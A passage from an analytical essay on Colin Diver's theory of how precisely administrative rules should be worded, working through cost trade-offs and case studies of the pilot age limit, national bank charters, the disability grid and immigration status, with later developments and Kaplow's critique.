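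Unanimity among ten agencies is a demanding test, because if nine approved a claim and one denied it, the claim would fail the test even though 80 percent of the possible pairs of agencies would agree. GAO did not choose the claims at random, so the 22 percent figure cannot be generalized to the 2.5 million claims that agencies processed in 1975. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which was responsible for the program, had serious reservations about whether the findings were valid and representative.

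At least six agencies in the test agreed on whether to approve or deny 119 of the claims, but in 95 of those cases they disagreed about the reasons. For example, some thought that a claimant's condition met the medical criteria, while others thought that it only equaled them in severity. Matching verdicts can therefore make words seem clearer than they are, and the same disagreement about reasons may produce different verdicts in a later case.

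The Social Security Administration, which had issued the criteria, decided the same claims and agreed with the majority on 76 of the 119. That gives a congruence score of roughly 0.64, if the administration's answers were the ones its policy required. The agencies often agreed with one another on a verdict that the administration rejected. But GAO blamed unclear criteria for only part of the disagreement. Training also differed between states, and the system for checking decisions worked poorly, so a low score in such a test does not prove that the wording caused it.

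State officials' complaints to GAO show why it is useful to separate transparency from accessibility. The officials named 42 terms in the medical criteria that they found too vague, including "moderate", "recurrent" and "marked". They also objected to criteria that were clear but hard to satisfy. A claim of epilepsy needed a detailed description of a typical seizure, preferably one that a physician had witnessed, but physicians are seldom present. Defining "marked" more clearly would help with the first complaint, but fixing the epilepsy requirement would mean accepting a different kind of evidence. One agency received 318 instructions in one year, so its staff could also struggle to find an instruction even if it was clear.

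Diver cites the later review in *The Bellmon Report* as an example of comparing different people's decisions on the same case. The review covered 3,600 claims, and the judges had allowed 64 percent of them. The Appeals Council, which reviews judges' decisions and applies the same standards, would have allowed 48 percent. Based on the published figures, the judges and the Council agreed on about 69 percent of claims. They would have agreed on 49 percent if each had allowed its share of claims at random. Reviewers in the Office of Assessment, who applied the state agencies' standards, would have allowed only 13 percent.

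The Social Security Administration treated the Council's decisions as correct under the judges' standards and the Office's as correct under the state agencies' standards, so it had two sets of "correct" answers to the same claims. One set allowed nearly four times as many claims as the other. A researcher measuring congruence would get very different scores depending on which set she used. Diver's experiment needs a rulemaker who knows what answer it wants in each case, and an organization with several decision-makers may have no such rulemaker.

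The review also shows that a decision can depend heavily on how researchers present the case. The Social Security Administration removed all information about the claimant's appearance at the hearing from some of the files and gave those files to other judges, who allowed 46 percent of the claims. The original judges had allowed more than 60 percent. Inspectors who only read about ten hypothetical pilots might likewise reach different verdicts than if they had met the pilots and watched them fly.

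## How does Diver choose between a simple rule, a vague standard and a detailed table?

The experiment with four inspectors produced three scores each for Model I (the age limit), Model II (the ban on "unreasonable risk") and Model III (the medical tables), but no way to combine them into a total. To choose a formulation, the rulemaker has to decide how much weight to give each quality.

Diver thought that moral principles could not settle this choice, because transparency serves equal treatment, accessibility serves dignity, and congruence serves the law's own moral aim. A rulemaker could therefore defend any of the three formulations as the fairest.

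Diver therefore proposed to compare formulations of a rule by social utility, the good that each does to everyone less the harm. He did not think this was the only way to judge a rule, or always the best, and he accepted that courts might do better to treat some disputes as questions of moral judgment or liberty. But he doubted that anyone could resolve most conflicts in administrative policy by declaring one principle supreme.

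### Four kinds of cost

Diver groups costs under four headings (compliance, over- and under-inclusion, rulemaking and application). Each heading matters more for some laws than for others, so drafters can use them to decide which quality to favor in a particular law.

Compliance matters most when a law forbids harmful conduct, especially conduct that is easy to hide, such as overfishing or shipping dangerous chemicals unsafely. Diver expects these laws to use clear, simple wording. ACUS, the federal advisory body for which he had written a report, adds that compliance is harder to achieve when a rule's audience is large and relatively unsophisticated. Compliance matters much less when a rule sorts people by a condition they did not choose, such as disability, because people don't become disabled in response to an agency's definition.

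Over- and under-inclusion matter most when a single mistake does great harm. The Supreme Court, for example, has objected to rigid death penalty statutes, and Diver attributes this to the severe harm of a wrongful execution. In such cases, he expects rational drafters to accept wording that is flexible, like Model II, or intricate, like Model III.

Application costs matter most when officials have to decide a great many cases. Of four agencies whose fines Diver had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the largest caseload and the most transparent standard for setting penalties, though four agencies are a small sample. Supervision adds to these costs. If an agency's inspectors work in hundreds of places, their superiors can check decisions more easily against a clear rule than a vague one.

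The effort of making rules matters most in bodies such as legislatures, where many people must agree. A precise rule can offset some of this effort for an agency that has to explain every refusal to the applicant, because staff can point to the rule instead of writing a new justification each time.

### Exchanging one kind of error for another

A more transparent rule does not always produce fewer mistakes. In the invented experiment, an agency that replaced the vague standard (Model II) with the age limit (Model I) would go from 8 wrong answers out of 40, probably caused by misapplication, to 12 caused by misspecification. The comparison depends on how well inspectors apply the vague standard. If they had split evenly on seven pilots instead of four, they would have given 14 wrong answers, and the age limit would have been more accurate.

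ACUS uses the term "misapplication costs" for both kinds of error. It saw no reason to think that precise wording generally produces more errors, or more serious ones. It expected drafting errors mainly where a rule covers very different kinds of conduct or conditions change quickly, and misreadings of vague wording mainly where many separate offices apply the rule.

High stakes can therefore favor either flexible or fixed wording. Diver's death penalty example suggests that they favor flexibility, but ACUS thought a fixed retirement age for pilots might be justified despite its inaccuracy, because misjudging one pilot could lead to an airline accident. The drafter has to ask which mistakes would do the most harm and which wording would produce more of them.

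Agencies can review officials' decisions to catch misapplication, but review is expensive. They can grant exceptions to reduce misspecification, but Diver warns that people will keep demanding changes to an arbitrary rule, and that handling waiver requests can take much of the effort Model II would have required. ACUS also pointed out in 2017 that if an agency lets one firm depart from a stated policy, other firms may accuse it of favoring a competitor and lose faith in its consistency.

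ACUS suggested other ways to limit the damage. An agency can use simple tests to settle the extreme cases and examine the rest more closely, or it can let officials choose from a range of outcomes instead of only yes or no.

### Putting prices on the three models

Suppose, again with invented prices, that an inspector's time costs 1 dollar a minute and every wrong decision does the same amount of harm. The expected cost of a decision is the cost of the inspector's time plus the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the harm it does. Under Model II, an inspector spends 15 minutes on a decision and is wrong 20 percent of the time. If a wrong decision does 100 dollars of harm, the expected cost is 15 plus 20, or 35 dollars.

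| Cost of a wrong decision | Model I (age 60) | Model II ("unreasonable risk") | Model III (tables) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $31 | $35 | $52.50 | Model I |
| $200 | $61 | $55 | $65 | Model II |
| $1,000 | $301 | $215 | $165 | Model III |

Model I is cheapest when a wrong decision costs less than 140 dollars, and Model III is cheapest above about 333 dollars. Model II is cheapest in between, but if its inspectors took 25 minutes per decision instead of 15, it would never be cheapest, whatever a wrong decision cost.

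Real mistakes about pilots would cost far more than 1,000 dollars. On the earlier figures, an accident costs 500 million dollars and a replacement pilot costs 200,000. Keeping a pilot with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an accident would have an expected cost to society of 250,000 dollars, which is 50,000 more than replacing him. The inspector's 40 minutes hardly matter compared with losses of that size, so the rulemaker should choose the most accurate formulation she can find. Model III would be the best choice only if somebody could draw up tables that predict accidents.

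Suppose drafting those tables also costs 1 million dollars, while the other two models cost almost nothing to draft. When a wrong decision costs 1,000 dollars, Model III saves 50 dollars a decision compared with Model II, so the agency needs 20,000 decisions to recover the drafting cost. Over 100,000 decisions, drafting adds 10 dollars to each, and Model III is still cheapest at 175 dollars. Over 1,000 decisions, drafting adds 1,000 dollars to each, which brings Model III to 1,165 dollars a decision, and the agency should use Model II at 215 dollars.

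These figures leave out the cost of disputes, which Diver expects to be high under Model II because pilots and officials can argue at length over what is reasonable. Even a few disputes could change the result when a wrong decision costs 200 dollars, because Model II is then only 6 dollars cheaper than Model I. If one in every hundred Model II decisions led to a 1,000-dollar hearing, Model II would cost an average of 10 dollars more per decision, and Model I would become the cheapest. The figures also assume that every pilot obeys the inspector and that nobody spends money campaigning against the age limit.

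### Three predictions

Diver uses the four headings to explain why some types of law are usually more transparent than others. He expects rules for the public to be more transparent than internal rules, since an agency can train and supervise its own staff. He is therefore not dismayed that courts tolerated vague policies on whom to prosecute, although many academics wanted reform.

He also expects liability rules, which define violations, to be more transparent than sanctioning rules, which determine penalties. Everyone covered by a liability rule has to understand it, while only a few officials apply a sanctioning rule, and only after finding a violation. Clear penalties may do little to increase compliance when the possible penalties are small. Many regulators believed that uncertainty deters people better in such cases.

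A precise scale of penalties is also hard to get right. Suppose a company gains 1,000 dollars from a violation and officials detect one violation in ten. Ignoring other costs to the company, the fine must be at least 10,000 dollars to remove the expected gain. If officials detect half the violations, 2,000 dollars is enough. A fixed fine of 5,000 dollars would be too low in the first case and higher than necessary in the second. Officials may also want a penalty to compensate victims or express blame, which could require a different amount.

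The federal rules on transporting hazardous materials followed this pattern. ACUS found that the rules specified exactly how to comply but left agency lawyers wide discretion over fines of up to $10,000. ACUS defended this discretion because lawyers could use it to soften the effects of rules that inevitably covered too much. But agencies with huge caseloads and many scattered officials, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had detailed penalty standards, as one would expect from Diver's reasoning about application costs.

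Finally, he expects criteria for granting licenses to be less transparent than prohibitions. Licensing officials try to predict how applicants will behave, and often have to judge complicated questions, such as how a new competitor will affect a market. They may also have to choose the best of several applicants, and a simple rule is likely to rank them badly. Application costs do not clearly favor more or less transparency, because licensing cases are fairly rare but the applicants have a lot at stake. But he expects clearer rules for driving licenses and many occupational licenses, where officials make many decisions that each matter little to society.

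These predictions explain patterns that lawyers had already noticed, so fitting those patterns gives them only limited support. A stronger test would be to measure caseloads, supervision costs and error costs at many agencies, predict how transparent their rules should be, and only then read the rules.

### Why rulemakers miss the best choice

The calculation is a guide to what rulemakers should do, but Diver did not assume they would follow it. He agreed with Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, that administrators look for a good-enough policy and then adjust it when problems appear. This can improve bad rules, but only if rulemakers learn what harm the rules do and have a reason to care.

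Rulemakers often hear most from people who are easy to organize. Pilots objected strongly to the federal age limit, while passengers, who might have gained more from it in total, were silent. Pilots were easier to organize because there were fewer of them, each had more at stake, and they already had an association. A rulemaker who judged the rule's harm by the volume of complaints could therefore relax it when she should not.

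He argues that vague standards in television licensing benefited the stations that already held licenses. A rival could not predict whether it would win, and preparing an application for a station in a major market cost about $250,000 in 1969. Between 1961 and 1978, applicants competed for a television license in only 17 hearings. ACUS agreed that vagueness might have discouraged challengers, but thought the standards were vague mainly because the country had no agreed idea of good broadcasting. Both explanations fit the facts, so the vagueness alone does not show that the stations had captured the rulemaker.

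When benefit claimants appeal, they show officials where a rigid rule gives the wrong result or a vague one confuses people. Claimants requested more than 300,000 disability hearings in 1982. But Diver doubted that everyone could make themselves heard this way. People turned down by a housing authority may be too demoralized to demand clearer standards, and others may face barriers of language or culture.

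Even a well-informed agency may ignore costs that fall on other people. If the pilots' agency counts only its inspectors' time, it will choose Model I at every price in the table for a wrong decision. When a wrong decision costs 1,000 dollars, this choice saves the agency 39 dollars per decision compared with Model III but raises the total cost to society by 136 dollars. Diver thinks such motives may help explain why health and safety regulators often write rigid rules. A legislature that leaves enforcement to others has the opposite incentive, to write vague laws.

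Diver expects an agency's internal rules to be closer to the best level of precision than its rules for the public, because the agency bears most of the costs of its internal rules. Congress can also make an agency care about outsiders by threatening its budget or holding hearings, but he expects outsiders' complaints to have much less force by the time they reach the agency this way.

Officials who expect to leave soon give less weight to later benefits. Suppose detailed tables would cost $1 million now and save $300,000 at the end of each of the next ten years. If the agency discounts future savings at 5 percent a year, the savings are worth about $2.3 million today, and it should draft the tables. An appointee who discounts them at 50 percent a year will value them at about $590,000 and refuse.

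The head of a new agency may also want quick results, which favors rules that officials can issue immediately and enforce mechanically. Soon after its creation, OSHA turned thousands of voluntary industry guidelines into mandatory standards, and only much later began to deal with the ones that made little sense. Diver expects that in older agencies, career staff, who can wait longer for results, will restrain this impatience.

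Cautious officials may prefer vague words, just as legislators who want to avoid blame may. Diver expects this mainly when political conflict is intense, because a precise rule makes it obvious whose interests the agency has put first, and the losers will attack it.

### Advice to courts and agencies

Despite these failures, Diver wants courts to defer broadly to agencies on how to word their rules, because an agency can investigate a rule's effects in general, while judges usually see how it worked in one case. Judges should look hardest at rules that political pressure is least likely to correct, such as those that harm benefit claimants or the unorganized people whom a regulation is supposed to protect. They should also tolerate wrong results more readily in borderline cases than in extreme ones.

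Diver asks judges to treat his three predictions as presumptions. For example, they would demand more transparency from a prohibition than from a licensing standard. This is risky if self-interest helped to produce the pattern he predicts. A court that expected licensing standards to be vague might approve the television standards that he thought protected existing stations. His advice to look out for unorganized groups reduces this risk, but only if judges can tell when a vague rule is hurting such a group.

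In July 1983, four months before Diver's article appeared, ACUS issued a statement on how precisely agencies should word their policies. It reaffirmed the recommendation in ACUS (1973) that agencies should articulate their policies "to the greatest extent feasible". ACUS also attached a committee's guidelines, without endorsing every conclusion in them. The guidelines use almost the same four cost headings as Diver, and under them agencies should not aim for maximum precision in every case. That advice is consistent with the 1973 recommendation only if excessive cost can make further precision unfeasible.

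The guidelines advise agencies to put substantial resources into writing precise rules when compliance is likely to be a serious problem, when case-by-case application would be expensive, or when a clear rule would save many later explanations. They give the same advice when misreadings of a vague rule are a greater danger than errors in a clear one. The guidelines draw on nine federal programs, including the four that Diver examines.

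In another program, the Securities and Exchange Commission had adopted five objective tests for when people could resell unregistered securities, instead of reviewing individual requests. Sellers probably saved a good deal in legal fees, but the tests were at first so strict that they discouraged investment, and so complex that they used up part of the savings. The Commission had to revise them often.

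The Labor Department had a different problem with its 1977 rules on hiring foreign workers. The rules described in great detail how employers first had to look for American workers, and this detail raised many new questions of interpretation. Officials spent longer on each case, partly because the rules were more complex and partly because the department had also changed the test.

The federal Parole Board once worked from a list of 33 general factors and gave no reasons for its decisions. In 1971 it adopted a table that gave a range of prison time based on the severity of the offense and the risk of reoffending. Officials could depart from that range. ACUS found that decisions became somewhat more consistent but cost somewhat more, and it could not tell whether they had become more accurate. It thought the main benefit might be that people saw the parole system as fairer, but found this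 hard to include in a comparison of costs and benefits.

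## Does the model explain real rules?

Diver tries his calculus on four federal rules. He calls this its "acid test": whether it can support confident judgments about particular formulations. Three of the rules match his models. The age limit for pilots is Model I, the standards for opening a national bank are Model II, and the table for deciding disability claims is Model III. He defends all three against their critics. The fourth, on when foreign visitors may settle permanently, is another vague standard and the only one he condemns.

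### The age limit for pilots

In 1959, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred airline pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. It admitted that its data did not show at what age a pilot became dangerous and that it chose 60 for lack of a better basis. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union, lost a court challenge in 1960. Several pilots later asked for individual exemptions, and the FAA refused them all without a hearing. Congress then ordered a medical study. In 1981, the panel reported that it had found no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other age, but it advised keeping the rule. Accidents caused by incapacity become more likely as pilots get older, and no test predicted the loss of function well enough to replace the age limit.

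Diver did not think evasion was a serious risk, because flying an airliner is a visible job and the airlines help to police it. He worried more about hearings. A pilot who loses his career has a strong claim to a hearing, so a vague standard could lead to expensive proceedings for a large share of the pilots it affected. In 1959 the FAA expected only 80 pilots to reach 60 by 1962, but by the early 1980s the number was 500 to 1,000 a year.

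Grounding healthy pilots cost little in 1959, because airlines were switching to jets and even experienced pilots needed extensive retraining. By 1983 the switch was over, and ALPA estimated that training a new pilot cost $250,000. Doctors had become better at measuring many bodily functions, but for others, especially intellectual and psychological ones, nobody had found a better predictor than age. Diver concluded that keeping the rule and relaxing it both had greater drawbacks than before, since more good pilots were retiring early but a more lenient rule would also put more passengers at risk. Because these drawbacks were so hard to weigh, he thought even a modest saving on hearings was reason enough to keep the rule.

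This is the weakest step in Diver's argument. A small saving should settle the question only if the large costs on each side are about equal, and he gives no reason to think they were. If a safe pilot flies for five more years, his airline can put off spending $250,000 on a replacement, and at 5 percent interest that delay is worth about $54,000. For 1,000 pilots retiring in a year, the saving would be $54 million. If an accident costs $500 million, as in the earlier invented example, one extra accident for every nine years of retirements would cancel the saving. Nobody knew whether the real accident rate would be higher or lower than that. Hearings for all 1,000 pilots, at an invented $10,000 each, would add only $10 million.

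Diver also compared the age limit only with other kinds of rule, not with other age limits. A limit of 65 would be as clear as a limit of 60 and as cheap to apply, so the saving on hearings is no reason to prefer 60.

### From 60 to 65

The limit stayed at 60 for another 24 years. In *The Age 60 Rule* (1995), FAA responded to a petition from another pilots' group to abolish the rule, but did not raise the limit. Pressure from abroad finally led to the change. According to FAA's *Age 65 Law Update*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, raised its limit for certain pilots on international flights from 60 to 65 in November 2006. Foreign pilots over 60 were already flying into the United States, as FAA (2006) noted when it set up a committee on the question. U.S. Congress' *Fair Treatment for Experienced Pilots Act*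 (2007) let American airline pilots fly until 65 as part of a crew.

The change is compatible with Diver's calculus, since he had seen that the cost of replacing pilots was growing. But Congress had a simpler reason to act. Grounding Americans at 60 was hard to justify while foreign pilots of 62 landed at the same airports, regardless of the costs and benefits of either age limit.

The limit has not moved since. In 2025 the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, asked ICAO to raise it to 67. Delegates considered the medical science inconclusive and called for more data, Jordaan reports in *Outcomes of the 42nd ICAO Assembly (AVMED)*. The pilots' union ALPA welcomed the outcome in *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025) and noted that Congress had also rejected an increase the year before. ALPA had fought the age-60 rule for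 two decades but gave up in 1980, after it had adjusted pilots' pay and pensions to retirement at 60. The FAA's current head, Bryan Bedford, disagrees with the union. View from the Wing's *Pilots Are Forced To Quit At 65* quotes him calling the limit "arbitrary".

Diver's point about the lack of a better predictor still holds. ICAO (2025) surveyed 193 countries about their age limits for pilots and received 70 replies. It concluded that medical and operational data were too limited for an "evidence-informed decision" on the right age. It wants to assess each pilot's risk individually but says it is "not there yet". Some countries told ICAO that poorer thinking and slower reactions were a bigger danger than physical disease. These are much the same functions that doctors could not test well enough in 1983.

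Meanwhile, the loss from early retirement is probably growing. CAPA's *IATA* (2026), a note from an aviation research firm, reports that 40.4 percent of American pilots were 55 or older in 2025, up almost 20 percentage points since 1999. Congress has also begun to vary the limit by type of flying. PolicyRisk's *Age Standards for Pilots*, a summary of the statute as of April 2026, explains that the law lets some large operators outside the scheduled airlines retire their pilots at 70.

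### Opening a national bank

The Comptroller of the Currency decides who may open a national bank. Until 1976 the office's published policy merely listed five factors to investigate: the proposed bank's capital, its likely earnings, the community's needs, the character of the people involved and the managers' experience. Comptrollers did not weight the factors and rarely explained their decisions. After criticism from a law professor and from ACUS, the Comptroller published a longer list in 1976 with a few firm tests, such as a minimum of $1 million in capital and a 10 percent limit on any one person's share of the stock. In 1980 the office replaced these tests with "sufficient" capital and "wide distribution" of stock.

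Diver thought the vagueness should "neither surprise nor dismay us". The office received only about 120 formal applications a year in the 1970s. An examiner made a field visit, a few officials reviewed the file, and the Comptroller kept tight control of the result. Courts demanded little explanation for a refusal, and disappointed applicants could try again or ask a state for a charter instead. Clear rules would therefore have saved little effort. They would also have been hard to write, because a new bank's prospects depend on its managers, its competitors and the local economy. The office's economists had tried to build better predictive models of a new bank's effects, with discouraging results.

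Diver assumes here that officials would make fewer serious mistakes under a vague standard than under a clear rule. The Senate committee staff who attacked the standard in 1980 had evidence against this. They found that several of the office's economic forecasts had been far off and that its reviewers often disagreed with one another. Diver reports these findings but never weighs them against the mistakes that a clear rule might cause.

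The office approved 18 percent of applications in 1967, 66 percent in 1973, 45 percent in 1977 and 88 percent in 1980. Diver treats these swings as a sign that economic conditions change too much for fixed rules. But they may also reflect changes in what Comptrollers wanted, and he attributes the last rise to a more competitive policy that the office adopted well before announcing it. An applicant who read the published standard in 1977 could not have known that the approval rate would nearly double by 1980.

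Another reason decisions cost little was that applicants had no right to full hearings or detailed reasons. If Congress had given them that right, clear rules would have saved much more. Diver acknowledges this limit. He defends the vague standard as suitable for an informal system, without claiming that the system was good.

He does not ask whether existing banks benefited from the vagueness, as he thought television stations did. The 1976 policy, which was the most precise, came from the Comptroller who approved the smallest share of applications that decade. This suggests that a policy could be precise and still protect existing banks.

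### The disability grid

In 1956 Congress defined disability as the inability to do any substantial work because of a lasting physical or mental impairment. The Social Security Administration wrote detailed medical criteria, but its officials still had to judge whether someone with a bad back and little schooling could do some other job. They relied heavily on vocational experts.

In 1978 the agency replaced much of this judgment with a table, known as the grid. An official first establishes how much physical exertion a claimant can manage, and then the claimant's age, education and work experience. The table lists each combination as "disabled" or "not disabled". It divides age into four categories and work experience into three. It covers only claims based on limits on physical exertion, which were most of the claims not already settled by the medical criteria.

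The program received 1.23 million applications in 1981. Fifty state agencies and about 700 judges, whom Diver calls "fiercely independent," decided the claims. Processing a claim cost an average of $171 in 1978, but one study put the cost of a hearing at $500 to $1,000. Delay also burdened claimants. The 551,500 people who won benefits in 1976 had waited an average of 105 days.

Diver thought a clear table was worth its complexity at this scale. Supervisors could use it to correct inconsistent decisions, and officials could point to it when they had to explain why they refused a claim. The complexity did not interfere with anyone's private plans, because people do not arrange their lives around the definition of disability. Officials would also have needed most of the same evidence under a simpler standard.

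His evidence for the savings is weak. The average time to process a hearing fell from 249 days in 1976 to 145 in 1979, but the agency adopted the grid only in 1978, so other changes must explain part of the fall. Clearer medical criteria from earlier years may have helped.

The grid also depends on officials first judging how much a claimant can lift. Two judges who agree about every entry in the grid can still disagree about this and reach opposite verdicts. Diver counts this discretion as an advantage because officials can use it to avoid terrible results. But the more freely they use it, the less consistent their decisions become. Using it to improve accuracy also reduces some of the savings he expects from a clear rule.

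### Why mistakes near the boundary cost less

Diver accepts that the grid makes mistakes. He doubts, for example, that every unskilled, uneducated person in his late 40s who can do only sedentary work is fit for a job. He defends the grid by arguing that most of its mistakes involve borderline cases and therefore do little harm.

If the boundary is in the right place, the benefit to society of supporting a person exactly on it equals the cost, including the work the person might otherwise have done, so society loses nothing whichever way officials decide that case. For someone slightly more disabled, paying is slightly better than refusing, and the difference grows with the severity of the disability.

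Suppose officials could score disability from 0 to 100, payment was worthwhile above 50, and a wrong decision cost society $500 for every point between the claimant's score and 50. Refusing someone who scores 52 would cost $1,000, while refusing someone who scores 90 would cost $20,000. A table that led officials to refuse 15 people at 52 would therefore do less harm than a vague standard that led them to refuse one person at 90.

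This reasoning applies to society as a whole, since the money a claimant loses stays with taxpayers, but the loss to the claimant can be large. Diver cites an estimate that the average disability claim was worth $30,000 to the claimant. Two people with scores of 49 and 51 have almost the same disability, but one gets $30,000 and the other gets nothing. Anyone who cares mainly about equal treatment will find that hard to accept, however small the loss to society.

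The argument also requires the grid's mistakes to be near the boundary, and Diver has no figures for this. He relies on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's analysis of how officials examine a claim. Officials first use simple tests to settle the obvious cases at both extremes, then apply more refined criteria to the rest. "Intuitively, at least," Diver writes, the grid covers the most deserving people.

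That works only if officials apply the early tests reliably. One of them is whether the impairment is severe enough to consider, which Diver lists among the judgments the rule leaves to officials' discretion. An official who sets the severity threshold too high could turn away seriously disabled people before anyone consults the table.

### Attempts to revise the grid

The grid has lasted for more than 40 years, but the information officials use to decide what work a claimant could do is badly out of date. Social Security News' *Trump Administration Drops Plan To Alter Grid Regs* (2025), a blog post quoting the Washington Post, notes that the agency's job database until recently included nut sorters and telephone quotation clerks. The government had spent more than $350 million on a replacement.

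In 2025 the agency was drafting a rule that would have used the new job data and, according to officials who spoke to ProPublica, almost entirely removed age as a factor. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote to the agency's commissioner in October that the plan could become one of the most devastating cuts ever to Social Security. In November the Washington Post reported that the administration had abandoned the rule and halted the jobs project. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, pointed out that the agency had signaled in the spring that it would propose new disability rules, but a White House official told Axios that the White House had seen no such proposal.

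Removing age would have made the table simpler and cheaper to apply. But the dispute was about whether older workers should keep their benefits, which is a question about the program's aim. Diver's calculus takes the aim as given, so it could not have settled the dispute.

The model could help with the jobs project. Spread over ten years at a million claims a year, $350 million is $35 a claim. That would be a good investment if current data prevented even a small number of expensive hearings or serious mistakes. The money had also already been spent, so only the cost of finishing the project should have counted against it. Unless that cost was very high, stopping is hard to justify on Diver's terms. His account of how organized groups influence rulemakers fits the episode better, because opposition to one part of the rule seems to have stopped the other.

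The agency has continued to revise the instructions that accompany the table. Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) describes an October 2026 revision for people who can do some sedentary work but not the full range. Officials have to judge whether a person's limitations slightly or significantly reduce the jobs open to them. So for claimants who fall between the table's categories, the agency uses a standard and gives its staff guidance on applying it. Diver had noticed the same mixture of rules and standards in 1983.

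### Permission to stay

Before 1952, a foreign visitor who wanted to settle in the United States had to go home and collect an immigrant visa from a consul. Congress then let the Attorney General grant permanent residence to people already in the country, if they met certain conditions and he chose to approve them "in his discretion". The conditions were fairly clear, but it was unclear how the discretion should be used. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), which handled the applications, told its officers not to refuse anyone with "substantial equities". In its published decisions, the INS counted a genuine marriage in an applicant's favor and illegal work against, but did not explain how to weigh them.

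The INS received 90,450 applications in fiscal 1977, about 750 times as many as the Comptroller received for bank charters in a typical year. Examiners in 36 district offices made the initial decisions. A superior had to review every discretionary refusal, and if no precedent applied, the examiner had to write a full discussion of the factors on both sides. Diver thought clearer rules would reduce this work. He also cites a 1972 study by the law professor Abraham Sofaer, who found that the INS eventually reversed more than 90 percent of the refusals that applicants appealed.

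In 1979 the INS proposed a list of six factors against an applicant and five in favor. Officers would have had to approve any eligible person with no factors against them, and would normally have refused people who had evaded the usual immigration process. The INS withdrew the draft in January 1981, explaining that nobody could foresee every relevant factor and that officers might apply a list too rigidly. Some district officials had also warned that lawyers would exploit the wording to bring endless appeals. Diver found this warning hard to take seriously. He thought clearer rules were more likely to reduce the cost of disputes, given the number of applications and how much was at stake for most applicants.

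Diver thought clear rules would sacrifice little accuracy. Congress might have wanted discretion to stop people from avoiding the normal channels, to protect foreign relations or to select people likely to contribute to society. He thought a clear rule could serve the first purpose and a separate rule for certain nationalities could serve the second. The third was harder, but he believed drafters could still specify most of the reasons for approving or refusing someone.

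The main weakness is that Diver's figures do not measure the discretionary part of the process. The 90,450 applications include people officers could accept or reject on the clear conditions alone, and he does not know how many refusals depended on discretion. The 90 percent figure covers only refusals that people appealed, and applicants with strong cases are more likely to appeal. For example, if officers refused 1,000 people, 50 appealed and 45 won, the appeals would reveal mistakes in only 4.5 percent of refusals. Sofaer's finding that the INS reversed discretionary refusals considerably more often than others is better evidence for Diver's view.

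Diver also admits that he does not know what Congress intended, so he cannot be sure how well a clearer rule would fit that aim. His criticism is still persuasive on one point, because approving eligible people with nothing against them would have simplified many decisions, and it is hard to see what mistakes it would have caused.

### Four cases as a test

| Rule | Cases a year | Who decided | Diver's verdict |
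|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot age limit (simple rule) | 500–1,000 pilots reaching 60 | Airlines and the FAA, from a birth date | Keep it |
| Bank charters (vague standard) | About 120 applications | One central office | Keep it |
| Disability grid (detailed table) | 1.23 million applications | 50 state agencies and about 700 judges | Keep it |
| Immigration status (vague standard) | 90,450 applications | 36 district offices | Make it clearer |

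Diver's verdicts on banks, disability and immigration also follow from a much simpler rule of thumb, which is to write clear rules when many scattered officials decide many cases. These three examples are therefore little evidence that his fuller calculation works better. Deciding on the pilot rule takes more of the calculation, because relatively few pilots are involved and mistakes can be disastrous, but Diver also found the balance hardest to strike there.

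Diver chose the cases himself and knew what each agency had done before he analyzed it. With four kinds of cost to weigh and few numbers, he could often have defended the opposite choice. If the FAA had adopted the "unreasonable risk" standard in 1959, he could have pointed out that only 80 pilots would reach 60 by 1962, that hearings for so few people would be affordable, and that ending a safe pilot's career was a serious harm. To rule out that defense, he would have needed an estimate of how much riskier older pilots were. In the other cases, he didn't know how often the Comptroller's decisions were wrong, how serious the grid's mistakes were, or how many discretionary immigration refusals there were.

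When the INS rule failed the test, Diver concluded that the INS was wrong. That is reasonable for a guide to what agencies should do, but it means that comparing the guide with existing rules cannot show whether the guide is correct. To test it, a researcher would have to find out whether agencies that follow it have lower total costs.

The cases do show that the calculus can distinguish between similar complaints. ACUS had urged both the INS and the banking agencies to make their criteria more precise. Diver agreed about the INS but not about the Comptroller, and he gave reasons that others can check, such as the number of applications and how much explanation officials had to write.

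Comparing countries could provide a stronger test. AirlineGeeks' *Unanimous Support for CORSIA at ICAO General Assembly* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand among the places where pilots can keep working as long as they meet medical standards, though not on international routes after 65. Researchers could compare accidents, illnesses in flight and the cost of medical assessments there with those in countries that have a fixed limit, but so far they lack the records. ICAO found that countries define medical outcomes differently, that aviation doctors often cannot see reports of pilots who fall ill in flight, and that accidents are too rare to analyze easily.

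## What did later scholars correct or dispute?

Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), and again in his encyclopedia survey, that lawmakers should choose how detailed a law is separately from how early they fix its content, since a rule can be complex and a standard simple. Some of what Ehrlich, Posner and Diver said about precision is true of only one of these choices.

### Detail and timing

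On Kaplow's analysis, the two choices have different and sometimes opposite effects:

| | Fixing content earlier | Adding detail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing the law | Rises | Rises |
| Cost of learning what it requires | Falls | Rises |
| Cost of applying it in court | Falls | Rises |
| Main benefit | People know in advance what to do | The law treats more and less harmful conduct differently |
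| Most useful when | The same situation arises often | Harm varies widely and people can cheaply find out which category they are in |

The claim that a more precise law takes more work to write still holds, whether the precision comes from deciding questions in advance or from adding detail. Deciding questions in advance also makes a law less work to apply, but adding detail usually doesn't. Diver's comparison of the three pilot rules holds up fairly well because he scored clear wording and ease of use separately.

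Kaplow also argues that lawmakers deciding whether to write a rule should count how often people face the same situation, even if few of them ever go to court. Thousands of dry cleaners have to dispose of the same fluids, and a rule could guide them all without producing many lawsuits. Negligence suits are common, but some arise from accidents so unusual that nobody would have written a rule for them. Diver's caseloads are a good guide for benefits and licenses, where every application is a case, but they can make a prohibition look less useful than it is.

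Ehrlich and Posner pointed out that detailed rules go out of date quickly. Kaplow accepts that expected changes make a rule less valuable, but notes that people can still use its guidance until lawmakers revise it, as they often revise tax codes. He is also skeptical of waiting for a court to set a precedent. Waiting makes sense if lawmakers will learn something in the meantime, but they may learn less from a single lawsuit than from a study they could have commissioned years earlier.

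### Details that most people can ignore

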